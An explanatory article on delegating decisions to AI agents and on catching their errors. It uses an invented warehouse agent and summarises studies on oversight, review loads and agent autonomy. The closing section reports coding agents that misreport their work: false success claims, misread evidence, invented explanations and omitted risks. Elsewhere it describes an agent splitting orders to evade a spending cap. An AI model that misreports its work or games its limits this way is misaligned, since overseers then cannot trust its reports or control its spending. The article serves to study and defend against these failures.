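# Delegating decisions to AI systems and detecting when their account of the world is wrong

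## What is handed over, and how the world, the record and the report can differ

Delegation means giving a system a task and the authority to decide or act on it within stated limits. Organisations have long delegated ordering and bookkeeping to software. Now, when they delegate work to AI agents (programs, usually built around a language model, that carry out a series of steps on their own), they often also have the agents keep the record of that work and write the report that people read afterwards. The people in charge then know part of their operation only through that report, and they may have no other information to contradict it if it is wrong.

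The example throughout is an invented warehouse with 20,000 product lines. An AI agent keeps the stock records, reorders goods when they run low, and sends the manager a short report every Friday. Its scope of authority is the set of decisions and actions it may take without asking, including its access, spending limits and duration. The agent may edit the stock table and order from approved suppliers up to £2,000 at a time. Its authority lapses after a year unless the manager renews it.

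The goods on the shelves are the world state, meaning what is actually true in the part of the world the system handles. It need not be physical. For an agent that manages customer accounts, it may be the rows in a live database. The stock table records the goods, and the Friday report summarizes the table. Both are reconstructions, meaning any record, report, summary or stored belief in which a system represents the world state. People say "we have 48 of those" whether they have looked at the shelf, the table or the report, and on most days it doesn't matter which.

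On Tuesday a lorry leaves 48 boxes of work gloves at the wrong bay, and nobody enters the delivery. The table still lists zero, so the agent does its job and orders another 48. The Friday report lists gloves as out of stock and reordered. The report matches the table, but both are wrong about what is in the warehouse.

An error can also enter between the table and the report. Suppose the table correctly lists 310 lines at zero, but the report gives the number as 130. The manager then plans next week using the wrong number.

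Anyone with access to the table can count the rows and see that the 130 is wrong. To discover the gloves, somebody has to look in the loading bays or get evidence that the agent did not produce, such as the supplier's delivery note. Comparing a system's report with its own records takes little effort and is worth doing, but it cannot reveal a delivery that was never recorded.

### Terms

Errors differ in when they begin. If a clerk keys in 84 boxes where 48 arrived, the entry is wrong from the start. A stale record was correct when made, but the world has since changed. For example, the table lists 48 boxes on Monday, and on Wednesday a picker takes five without scanning them. Drift is a growing mismatch between the world and either a reconstruction of it or a model's predictions. If half a percent of the correct lines go wrong each week and nobody repairs any, the warehouse has 100 wrong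 lines after one week, about 980 after ten and about 4,600 after a year. The agent's demand forecast can also drift if it is based on last winter's sales and the customers have changed.

The difference determines where to look for the error. A check at entry can stop the 84. The same check will correctly pass the 48 on Monday, but by Thursday that approval no longer shows that the figure is right.

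The remaining terms concern what systems claim and how well people and checks catch them out.

| Term | Meaning | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| False success | A system's claim that a task is complete when the world state shows that it is not | The agent reports that it has ordered gloves; the supplier's website rejected the order |
| Unfaithful report | A report containing at least one claim about the system's own work that its records contradict or do not support | The report mentions a recount of aisle 12; the agent's log contains no recount |
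| Automation bias | The tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it | The manager sees an empty shelf, finds 48 in the table, and decides she is at the wrong shelf |
| Approval fatigue | The decline in attention when a person must approve many actions that are nearly all harmless | After 200 routine orders she approves one for 4,000 boxes that should have been 400 |
| Catch rate | The share of real errors that a reviewer or check finds | An aisle has 40 wrong lines and the clerk finds 30, a catch rate of 75% |
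| False alarm | A warning or rejection where nothing was wrong | A sudden fall in gloves sets off an alert; a customer had bought the lot |
| Independent check | A check whose evidence does not come from the system that it checks | A clerk counts the shelf without first looking at the table |
| Planted error | A known error that someone inserts on purpose to measure a reviewer's catch rate | The manager alters 20 quantities in a copy of the table and sees how many the reviewer finds |

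False success and unfaithful report overlap, but the first is judged against the world and the second against the agent's records. If the supplier confirmed the glove order and then lost it, the agent's claim to have restocked is a false success because no gloves came, even though the claim matches its records. Real agents make both kinds of error, and researchers have measured how often.

### When only the report is left

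A clerk who keeps the stock table and also walks the aisles has a second source of evidence without trying to, because she comes across the missing gloves as she walks. If an agent takes over the table and the clerk moves to other work, a manager who reads only the Friday report has no such source. The manager would read the same sentence whether the shelf was full or empty. She relies on output that she has no practical way to verify, which philosophers call epistemic dependence.

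Suppose that 5% of the items listed as in stock actually have empty shelves. The manager reads in the report that gloves are in stock, opens the table to confirm it, then asks the agent, which checks the table and confirms it again. The chance that the shelf is empty is still 5%, because all three answers come from the same entry, and further checks of that entry would not change it. Now suppose a clerk walks past who would notice an empty shelf nine times in ten and would never mistake a full one for an empty one. If he raises no alarm, the chance that the shelf is empty falls to (0.05 × 0.1) / (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95), or about half a percent, because he looked at the shelf rather than the table.

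The classic account of people losing that glance is *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) by Shoshana Zuboff, a social scientist at Harvard Business School. She spent years in workplaces that were adopting computers, including three pulp mills. The mill operators' knowledge was tied to the physical presence of the equipment, and they had rarely needed to put it into words. Computerisation moved them to control rooms, where they had to work from symbols. Zuboff argues that physical cues had required no inference, whereas an operator has to reason out what a figure on a screen refers to. Management Today's review of the book, *I wouldn't bank on IT* (1988), quotes an engineer she interviewed, who said that the operator must relate a dash on the display to a room 25 feet square and 24 feet high, full of pulp.

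Many operators did not trust the data on their screens. For *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?*, the information-systems scholar Andrew Burton-Jones and a team of coders collected passages from Zuboff's book about workers who felt that they could no longer see or touch their work, and about a "blunt mistrust of the electronic data". The workers also doubted their own actions, and Zuboff gives their question as "Have I done anything? How can I be sure?" Some began using closed-circuit television to watch the floors they used to walk.

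Other operators did the opposite. The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer transformations in the world of workers*, another review from the time, describes some who relied on the computer so completely that they could not recognise a real problem on the floor unless it showed up on their screens. This group is more worrying for anyone who now depends on an agent's reports, because these operators had stopped using the floor as a second source while it was still in front of them.

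The book also describes this trouble among managers. A banker told Zuboff that with the manual systems "we had a smell for errors", and that the new technology gave him nothing to sniff. Foremen with clear figures from a system became less inclined to find out why workers had behaved as they did. Some foremen also manipulated the data because they did not trust their own managers to interpret it fairly. In the passages that Burton-Jones collects, managers often colluded in ignoring how weak the link between their data and the workplace had become, because they needed the certainty the figures gave them.

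Zuboff's book draws on interviews and observation at eight workplaces, so it is good evidence of how people lose contact with what their data describe, but not of how often the data were wrong. The new system also helped operators at one mill, who used it to turn their old guesses about process costs into hard figures. *How does your organization know it's wrong*, a newsletter essay on AI by Charley Johnson, points out that a mill operator who suspected a problem could still go down to the floor and put a hand on the pipe. The warehouse manager can also check in person if she thinks of it, but a manager whose agent looks after stock in another country can mostly only check on other screens.

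Jannis Kallinikos, an organisational theorist at the London School of Economics, argues in *Information out of information* (2006) that information is valuable both because it describes some domain and because it can be related to existing descriptions, within that domain or across several. Relating descriptions to one another produces new information without anyone having to go back to the domain. *The Life of Information*, an essay he wrote with Jose Carlos Mariategui in Telos, gives the example of a bank that sorts a customer's transactions and finds spending habits that no single entry contained. The essay adds that frequent updating doesn't stop information from going out of date, because the more often people update it, the faster the last version loses its value.

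This argument is conceptual and has no measurements behind it, but a stock table can illustrate it. Suppose the table lists 12 pairs of safety goggles, the shelf holds none, and the agent reorders when the listed number falls below 10. Each time an order comes in, the picker finds the shelf empty, sends another brand and does not record the shortage. The listed number stays at 12, so the agent never reorders, and recorded sales of the goggles are zero. The agent therefore forecasts low demand and writes in the Friday report that the goggles are slow-moving. After a few such reports, the manager drops the line. Every step after the first entry follows correctly from the one before. The table, sales history, forecast and report all agree, but their agreement is not evidence that they are right, because they all derive from the same wrong number.

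Even a table without errors leaves things out. A stock table that records quantity but not condition can correctly list 48 boxes of gloves even if mice have got into them. In an essay that Shoshana Zuboff quotes on her website, Kallinikos writes that producing information is "never an innocent description" of a world that already existed. Whoever designs a record chooses what it contains, and that choice shapes what people see and act on.

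### Stock records before AI

Zuboff and Kallinikos did not count errors, but DeHoratius and Raman (2008), two researchers in retail operations, did. Their paper *Inventory Record Inaccuracy* examined nearly 370,000 stock records from 37 stores of one retailer and found 65% of them inaccurate. Many of the errors were small, since earlier figures from the same research put about a fifth of the records six or more items away from the physical count. At those rates, a warehouse with 20,000 lines would have 13,000 wrong records, about 4,000 of them wrong by six items or more. The rates may well not carry over to a warehouse, because the study covered a single retailer and its stores had shoppers in them.

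DeHoratius and Raman note that most stock-planning models had ignored record errors, and that the few that allowed for them treated them as random. They found that the errors were not entirely random. Differences between product categories accounted for 26.4% of the variance in inaccuracy, and differences between stores for only 2.7%. Auditing practices reduced the errors, while complex store environments and the way the retailer distributed its goods increased them. Together, the factors they identified explained 69.0% of the variance between categories and 67.6% of the variance between stores, or about a fifth of the total variance. Roughly 71% of the total lay between individual records, outside both groupings. A manager could use such a model to learn which categories to distrust, but would still have to count the stock of a particular line to find out whether its record was wrong.

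Inventory records still drift from the actual stock on the shelf. *The Sales You're Losing to an Inventory Record*, a trade article from Supply Chain Now, reports on a recent study of why this happens, which covered roughly 24,000 products in 11 stores of a large British grocery chain. According to the article, large retailers have all bought software that predicts demand and triggers orders, but almost none of that software checks whether the stock figure is correct.

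An agent that takes over such a table inherits its errors and adds some of its own. This suggests setting the limits first, because they determine how much harm a wrong entry can do before anyone notices. The next step is to learn which errors this kind of system is likely to make and choose checks that could find them. The row count that exposes a bad summary, for example, would have missed the error with the gloves. It is also necessary to measure what the checks miss, since a check may find nothing only because it is a poor check. After that, both the warehouse and the agent need to be monitored for changes, because a good result in March is weak evidence about September. When a warning comes, somebody has to notice it and correct the table, along with the orders and reports based on the wrong entry.

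## Setting the limits of a system's authority and tracking how they widen

A grant of authority sets out a system's scope of authority in writing. To draft one for the warehouse agent, the manager asks five questions about each kind of action the agent takes: how much harm an error would do, whether anyone could undo it, whether there is an independent check on the result, how long an error would go unnoticed, and who is responsible for it. Even within one job, the answers can differ a great deal from one kind of action to another.

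| | Reorder gloves for £400 | Change a stock figure | Drop a product line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of an error | £400 at most, less if the gloves sell | A needless order or an empty shelf, repeated for as long as the figure stands | Lost customers and a lost contract price |
| Undoing it | The supplier takes returns for 14 days | Restoring the figure is easy; recalling orders that relied on it is not | Hard once the supplier has promised the stock elsewhere |
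| Independent check | Delivery note and invoice | A count of the shelf | Customers' complaints |
| Time unnoticed | About a week | Months, if nobody counts | Months |
| Who answers | Warehouse manager | Warehouse manager | Commercial director |
| Authority | Act alone | Act alone, keep the old value, submit to regular counts | Propose only |

An error in a stock figure may last for months, as with the safety goggles, because only a count of the shelf can expose it. This risk exists even though changing a stock figure looks like the safest of these actions, since no money moves and one keystroke restores the old value. Whether anyone can undo an error also depends on when it is found. A mistaken glove order can be returned on day 10 but not on day 20, because the supplier's return period has ended by then.

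The most an agent can misspend is the amount it can spend each week multiplied by the number of weeks a fault can go unnoticed. Suppose the agent may spend £2,000 on an order and places 60 orders a week, and a systematic fault would surface only when the accounts department checks invoices every four weeks. The agent could then misspend 2,000 × 60 × 4 = £480,000 without exceeding its limit. A typical order costs about £400, so a normal week comes to £24,000. A weekly ceiling of £30,000 would leave room for normal orders and cut the worst case to £120,000. Checking invoices every week as well would, without any improvement in the agent, cut it to £30,000.

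One named person with the power to stop the agent should be accountable for it. If the grant of authority names "the purchasing team" instead, each member can assume that someone else is monitoring the agent.

### Google DeepMind's proposal

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), published in February 2026 by three Google DeepMind researchers, presents a much larger scheme along these lines. It defines delegation as a sequence of decisions that allocates a task and also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability, with clear roles and boundaries and a means of establishing trust. It describes tasks by eleven characteristics, including how serious a failure would be, how long the task runs, how hard its outcome is to verify and whether anyone can reverse its effects.

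Under what the researchers call "contract-first decomposition", a delegator hands over a task only if there is a precise way to verify its outcome. If the outcome is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the delegator keeps splitting the task until each piece can be verified with an available check. "Keep the shelves stocked" is too broad, but "place the order" can be checked against the supplier's confirmation, and "enter the delivery" against the supplier's delivery note. The delivery check would have exposed the 48 boxes of gloves at the wrong bay, but the order check would have passed, so the rule protects the manager only if she remembers to make entering deliveries a separate task with its own check.

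Tomašev and colleagues want stricter controls on actions that can't be reversed, such as making a financial trade, deleting a database or sending an email outside the organisation. If reversible work fails, the system may reassign it automatically, but if irreversible, high-stakes work fails, the system must stop immediately or pass the failure to a human. They count flagging a database entry as reversible. The entry itself can be changed back, but other actions may already have been based on it, as can happen with a wrong stock figure.

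One proposal is to widen an agent's authority in steps. An agent with little record of reliability works under mandatory oversight and caps on transaction value, while one with a strong record works with little intervention. An agent may hold standing permissions for routine, reversible tasks. For high-stakes tasks, it gets access only when it needs it and only until the task ends, with human approval where appropriate. Permissions can specify operations as well as tools, so an agent might be allowed to read certain rows of a database but not change them. An agent that passes work to another agent may pass on only the permissions that work requires. If an agent's reputation drops suddenly or its behaviour looks suspicious, the system immediately cancels its access and any access that other agents received through it.

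Accountability is harder to track in such chains. If agent A hires B and B hires C, A often can't observe C. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that B monitor C and send A a signed report on C's performance. A then has to judge how well B monitors. The signature identifies who made the report's claims, which helps in assigning blame later, but it doesn't make them true. If B looked only at C's log, the report is just a summary of that log. The researchers therefore want a trusted third party to certify B's monitoring.

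These proposals have not been tested in the field, and the paper contains no evidence that an organisation following them would catch more errors or lose less money. It raises the question of how many agents one person can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors, but gives no number. Its bidding markets, automated contracts and cryptographic proofs are meant for networks in which agents work for strangers, and a warehouse with one agent needs almost none of them. The researchers exempt short, predictable, low-stakes tasks, for which the procedure's overhead would outweigh its benefits.

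A person must also be able to take authority back. *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a workshop paper by Mateescu from September 2026, proposes five conditions for legitimate delegation: authorization, bounded scope, oversight that people can understand, the ability to contest what the system does, and the preservation of people's own skills. Mateescu argues that authority can't arise from passive use of a product or from accepting a platform's general terms, and that the user must remain able to suspend, change or revoke it. These are ethical conditions, and Mateescu does not test whether meeting them reduces errors, but they are easy to write as clauses.

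### A grant for the warehouse agent

| Clause | Terms |
|---|---|
| May do without asking | Read sales and stock records; change stock quantities, keeping the old value and the reason; order listed products from approved suppliers |
| Must ask first | Orders above the cap; new suppliers; cancelled orders; write-offs; dropping a product line |
| May not do | Change its own permissions, delete log entries, or share its logins with another system |
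| Spending cap | £2,000 per order and £30,000 per week; orders for the same product within seven days count as one |
| Outside evidence | Suppliers send confirmations, delivery notes and invoices straight to the accounts department |
| Expiry | 31 January 2028, one year after the start; the agent's logins stop working the same day |
| Stopping it | The warehouse manager or the shift supervisor can suspend ordering at any time, without giving a reason |
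| Evidence for another year | A clerk counts 300 randomly chosen lines before the start and again before renewal, and the share of wrong lines has not risen; the accounts department has matched every order to a delivery |
| Evidence for a £5,000 cap | On 100 orders between £2,000 and £5,000, the manager makes her own decision before seeing the agent's, and investigates every difference |
| Who answers | The warehouse manager, by name |

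The seven-day rule is there to stop an agent from getting a £3,600 order under the cap by splitting it into two orders of £1,800. An agent could do this without intending to evade the cap, if it has learned that smaller orders go through faster.

The agent's own account of its success doesn't count towards renewal, nor does its record on small orders count towards a higher cap. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent can build a good reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Two thousand correct orders for gloves and tape are weak evidence that the agent can judge a £4,500 order for shelving.

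Even 100 orders of the right size are modest evidence. If the agent made a serious mistake in 3% of such orders, it would have about a 5% chance of completing 100 without one (0.97^100 ≈ 0.048). A run of 100 without a serious mistake makes an error rate above 3% unlikely, but leaves 2% quite possible. At ten such orders a week, 2% means about ten bad orders a year, each worth up to £5,000. The manager has to weigh that against the time she would save by raising the £2,000 cap, and may reasonably decide to keep it.

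### How scope grows without a decision

Over time, an agent may come to have much more authority than it was granted, even though nobody decided to extend it. Mateescu lists two such failures: authority that comes from default settings or broad consent, and activity that expands beyond what the user first understood.

The manager's trust grows when nothing seems to go wrong, but the value of a clean record as evidence depends on how many errors she would have noticed. Suppose 200 orders pass without an apparent problem. If she would have noticed every error, an error rate above 1.5% is unlikely. If she would have noticed only one error in ten, the rate could be about 15%. As her trust grows, she checks less often and notices fewer errors, so she can become more confident over a year without learning much about the agent.

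Defaults can change without any action by the user. According to The Daily AI Digest's *D.A.D. Week In Review* (2026), Anthropic planned to make "auto mode" the default in its programming agent, Claude Code, for three classes of subscriber from 14 August 2026. The software used to ask permission before each action, but in auto mode a built-in classifier approves most of them. The classifier may well review actions better than a tired programmer, but a company whose rules require a person to approve every action could have been in breach of them once the default changed, without anyone on its staff having decided to change anything.

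As tasks get longer, each approval covers more actions. In February the manager approves one order for gloves. In June she approves a plan to restock for the summer, and the agent turns it into 85 orders. A log that counts approvals would show one in each case.

New tools add authority that is easy to overlook when they are installed. If the warehouse agent is given an email account to chase late deliveries, it can also use the account to accept a price increase or promise to return goods, and a supplier could reasonably hold the company to either. Restricting the tool would help. For example, the company could let the agent send only three fixed messages about delivery dates and have a person handle everything else.

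Finally, a system can produce more than people have time to review. In March, the agent sends the manager 60 orders above the cap, and she spends two minutes on each, or two hours in the month. In October, it sends her 120. If she still has two hours, she can halve the time she spends on each order or leave half of them unread. Either way, the agent in effect has more authority than it had in March.

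### Oversight given up, or changed in form

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examines how much freedom people give the company's agents. It draws on whole sessions in Claude Code and on a sample of 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public interface, which customers use to build their own agents. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running a program or sending a message. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying data, so Claude classified it, and the researchers checked its labels against internal data where they could.

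A turn in Claude Code lasts from the moment Claude starts working until it finishes, asks something or the user interrupts it. The median turn was about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The rise was smooth across model releases, so better models are unlikely to be the whole explanation. It partly reversed from mid-January, as the number of users doubled and people returned from their holidays to more tightly defined work. Three months of growth followed by a decline are weak grounds for predicting a trend.

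Experienced users let Claude Code act without approval more often, but they also interrupted it more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, in which Claude Code never stops to ask permission, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users. Both differences partly reflect which users stayed. The auto-approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start.

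Anthropic favours the view that people change how they oversee an agent as they get used to it, rather than giving up oversight. On this view, new users approve each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The rise in interruptions supports this, since people who had stopped paying attention would presumably interrupt less.

That support is weaker than it looks. A user who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing permission. Once she turns approvals off, interrupting is the main way left to stop it, so interruptions would rise somewhat even if she paid no more attention than before. Many interruptions also have little to do with catching errors. In Anthropic's sample, users supplied missing context or a correction in 32% of interruptions. In 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had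 enough help. If the same proportions hold for experienced users, they step in with context or a correction in about 3% of turns.

Anthropic's internal data can also be read both ways. From August to December 2025, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Perhaps people intervened less because the agent needed less help. But Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, so an error that both Claude and the user missed would count as a success.

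The data show that the form of oversight changed, but not whether the new form catches as many errors, because the study didn't count the errors that either kind of user missed. Much may depend on the length of the turn, since someone can watch an agent for 45 seconds but has probably gone to do something else during a 45-minute turn. Programming is also unusually forgiving, because programmers can test code before releasing it. Anthropic's researchers warn that the shift may be slower or take another form in fields where checking the work requires as much expertise as doing it.

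Across the public interface, 73% of tool calls appeared to have some human involvement. The researchers treat this as an upper bound because, when they checked Claude's classifications, it sometimes identified a human who wasn't there but was nearly always right when it found no human involved. Some customers may review the results later, though, where Anthropic can't see it. Involvement was also lower for harder work, at 67% of calls on highly complex tasks against 87% on the simplest. The researchers explain that approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply. That is reasonable, but it also means people were less often involved in the work where errors are presumably hardest to spot.

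Only 0.8% of calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is about 8,000 calls in the sample. At the same rate, an agent making 5,000 calls a week would take 40 irreversible actions a week. The count also treats each call in isolation, so changing a stock figure would count as reversible regardless of what the agent then ordered based on it.

The agent's questions also provide some oversight. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Such questions help only when the agent has reason to be unsure, and the warehouse agent had no reason to be unsure when its table listed no gloves.

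Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require a human to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells the agents that such a rule would slow down, so it has an interest in reaching this conclusion. The argument is still fair, given approval fatigue, but it supports dropping approvals only where somebody has shown that people step in when it matters.

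### When output exceeds review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring the loss of oversight, because it counts what reviewers did at one mid-sized software company. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they are merged. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by the number of merged pull requests.

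The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. To estimate how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting the tools with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same over those months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt the tools, and different methods put the average effect of adoption between about 14% and 42%.

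Human review did not keep up with the company's output. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%. The typical reviewer kept writing about three commented reviews a month while approving roughly twice as many changes without comment.

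For every 100 pull requests the company had in early 2025, it had about 310 at the end. Based on the reported percentages, the number with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no human reviewed rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99. Developers were reviewing more in total than before, but the work had grown much faster than their oversight.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. These signs are reassuring but limited, because somebody has to notice a fault before anyone reverses or fixes it, and fewer people were reading the code. The researchers also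 say that their measures don't cover defects, incidents or how hard the code will be to maintain.

The company set a target for merged changes but not for depth of review, so its measure of success did not reflect the decline in review. Late in the period, the company made it policy to send changes through AI review and automatic approval, but automated reviews had already outnumbered human ones for a long time. He and his colleagues recommend setting targets for review as well as output, and deciding in advance which changes can go in without human review. These figures come from one company with generous budgets for AI tools and many new projects, so they may not apply elsewhere. But any organisation whose agents produce more while its number of reviewers stays the same will have less reviewer time for each change.

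### What Anthropic delegates to its own system

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The Decoder distinguishes this from the company leadership's estimate of 90%, which includes scripts and experimental code. Neither figure shows who decided what to build or how closely anyone read the code.

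The typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. They are a better measure of the reviewing to be done, since an engineer who wanted to read everything would have about eight times as much to read. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has already become the constraint at the company. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change. When Anthropic ran it on old code, it found that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

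Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Anthropic's post on the pace of AI development. Campbell (2026) reported the figure for the technology site Engadget in September, in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Humans still supervise the work that Claude "leads", and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. The figure is therefore partly a system's classification of its own role, and it could change if the models rated the work differently, even if the division of work stayed the same.

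In November, outside evidence came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research with access to internal data and staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's findings that human researchers remain in control and that much of the acceleration comes from their use of AI as a research assistant, although METR sees "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". Employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. That estimate comes from informal polls and interviews, and it measures how productive people felt more than how much they had delegated.

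METR's findings don't contradict the 26%, because Claude can lead a quarter of the work under supervision while people remain in control of the whole. The share of work Claude leads may also be a poor guide to that work's importance. In a reply included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish describes METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

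Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. METR's conclusions are better evidence than Anthropic's word alone, because METR saw the data and reached its own view. But METR also says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and readers who can't see it can't judge which is right. Anthropic has promised a further report of its own.

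### What to log each month

The warehouse manager can record five things every month to find out whether the agent's authority has widened. She should take them from the purchase ledger, the access-control system and the approval screen, because she would have to verify any count the agent compiled about itself. The figures here are invented.

| Signal | How to count it | March | October |
|---|---|---|---|
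| Actions without approval | Orders in the purchase ledger with no matching approval | 240 of 300 | 480 of 600 |
| New permissions | Tools, logins and higher limits added since the previous month | 0 | 2 |
| Median review time | Time from opening a request to deciding it | 2 minutes | 1 minute |
| Override rate | Requests that the manager refused or changed | 5 of 60 | 2 of 120 |
| Expired grants still in use | Actions by logins that are past their end date | 0 | 12, from one login |

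The share of orders placed without approval is 80% in both months, so a chart of percentages would show a flat line. But the number of these orders has doubled, and so has the number of mistakes the agent can make before anyone looks. The log should therefore record both the share and the count.

The share of the agent's proposals that the manager overrides has fallen from about 8% to under 2%. The agent may be making better proposals, or the manager may have stopped reading them. She now spends half as long on each one, which suggests she may be reading less carefully, although people also get faster with practice. The log can't show which explanation is right, but planting errors in the queue could test whether she still catches them.

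The two new permissions are the email account and a weekly ceiling of £50,000. Someone raised the ceiling during a busy week and never lowered it, but the limit in the written grant is still £30,000. The manager should either restore the old ceiling or amend the grant after reviewing the evidence it requires. Until she does, the £30,000 limit should apply.

It helps to decide beforehand what will trigger a response. The manager might decide in February that if the median review time halves, she will either find more time for reviews or cut the number of orders the agent can propose. If she waits until October, she will be choosing the threshold during the autumn rush, when it is easiest to leave things as they are.

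The 12 actions under an expired grant came from a temporary login that a contractor set up for the spring stocktake. It should have stopped working in May. She can cancel it in a minute, but the 12 stock figures it changed are still in the table, and somebody has to count the stock on those shelves.

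## How AI agents misreport what they have done and what is the case

The warehouse manager takes her monthly counts from the purchase ledger because the agent's own account could be wrong. Researchers know a good deal about how such accounts go wrong, mostly from software work, where they can compare agents' reports with detailed logs.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) opens with a failed database repair. A user told a coding agent (an AI agent that writes and runs programs) that a server was failing because its database lacked some tables. The agent added code to create the tables at start-up and reported that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program look for them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-read its code only after a complaint, and found that the routine discarded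 every block of SQL, the language of database commands, because each block began with a comment. The agent had changed the program, so checking for a change would not have revealed that the tables were still missing.

### Five kinds of wrong account

Some errors start with a misread observation. One agent added four to-do files to a folder that already held six, then reported that the number of pending items had gone from 6 to 14, although the folder held only 10. Another agent ran a program that checks code for errors and kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked". The remaining line gave the number of files checked, and the agent reported "All clean." But that line can appear alongside error messages, which the filter would have removed, and a later check found a formatting error.

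An agent can also apply real evidence to the wrong thing. In another case that Yang and colleagues describe, an agent sent out a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The health check had passed, but it had tested the previous version, which was still running. The new version had not started. The warehouse agent would make the same mistake if it reported that aisle 12 was correct because a clerk's count of aisle 11 had matched the table.

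The database repair is a case of overstated success, where the agent claims more than its work achieved. The agent may have finished only part of the job, the work may fail under a condition that the agent said it would handle, or the agent may treat an intermediate step as proof of the final result. For example, one agent tested a plugin, a small add-on program, with a stand-in for the software it was meant to work with. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the plugin should start normally. The plugin hung on the user's next attempt.

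A faulty explanation gives a cause that the evidence doesn't support. *Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) reports a conversation in which a user could not find a file that the agent had mentioned. The agent said the file was in its own "sandbox", a separate area that the user's machine could not access. It then ran the same command inside the sandbox and got the same "file not found" error. The file had never existed, because a fault in the agent's tools had made every attempt to create it fail without a warning. A user who believed the explanation would have looked for a way into the sandbox.

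Finally, an agent may leave something out of its report. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent working on Django, a framework for building websites. The agent worked out that on sites with certain custom user accounts, a person who changed their password and then visited from another device could get a server error instead of a normal logout. Its progress reports did not describe this risk. A report with an omission can still be faithful in the sense used here, since every claim in it may match the records, so a reader can verify each sentence and still not learn about the problem.

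### Disputed claims and a random sample

Yang and colleagues took their cases from SWE-chat, a public collection of coding session logs that developers had agreed to share. They looked for exchanges in which a user challenged an agent's claim about its work and the agent then admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported. They also checked each claim against the session's records instead of relying on the agent's admission. They could not settle 56 of the 395 claims from the records, and sorted the other 339 into eleven subtypes within four categories. Overstated success accounted for 235 of the 339 (69.3%), misread observations for 45, faulty explanations for 42 and misattributed evidence for 28. A few claims fell into more than one category.

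Dealing with a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further turns by the user (median three) and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time, though half the cases needed less than six minutes. These figures include repairing the work as well as correcting the report. Some of that effort would have been necessary even if the agent had admitted from the start that the job was unfinished, so the figures overstate the effort caused by the false claim itself. But they leave out the time users spent reading, testing and typing.

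The 339 claims cannot show how common unfaithful reports are, because the researchers selected them for being disputed. Each was included only if a user spotted the problem and the agent admitted it. Estimating the rate would require knowing how many claims agents made in total and how many false ones were missed. The selection probably also affects which kinds of false claims appear in the sample. A server that won't start is hard to overlook, but few people would recount a to-do list, so overstated success may make up less than 69.3% of all false claims.

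A random sample avoids this problem because researchers check each report whether or not anyone complained. Yang and colleagues drew 500 other SWE-chat sessions at random and took one report from each where they could. That left 435 reports within the study's scope, and 162 of them (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. Of those, 62 had one such claim, 43 had two and 57 had three or more. The annotators marked a claim as unfaithful only if evidence contradicted it or it went beyond what the records showed. They did not mark a claim as unfaithful just because the agent had run no test.

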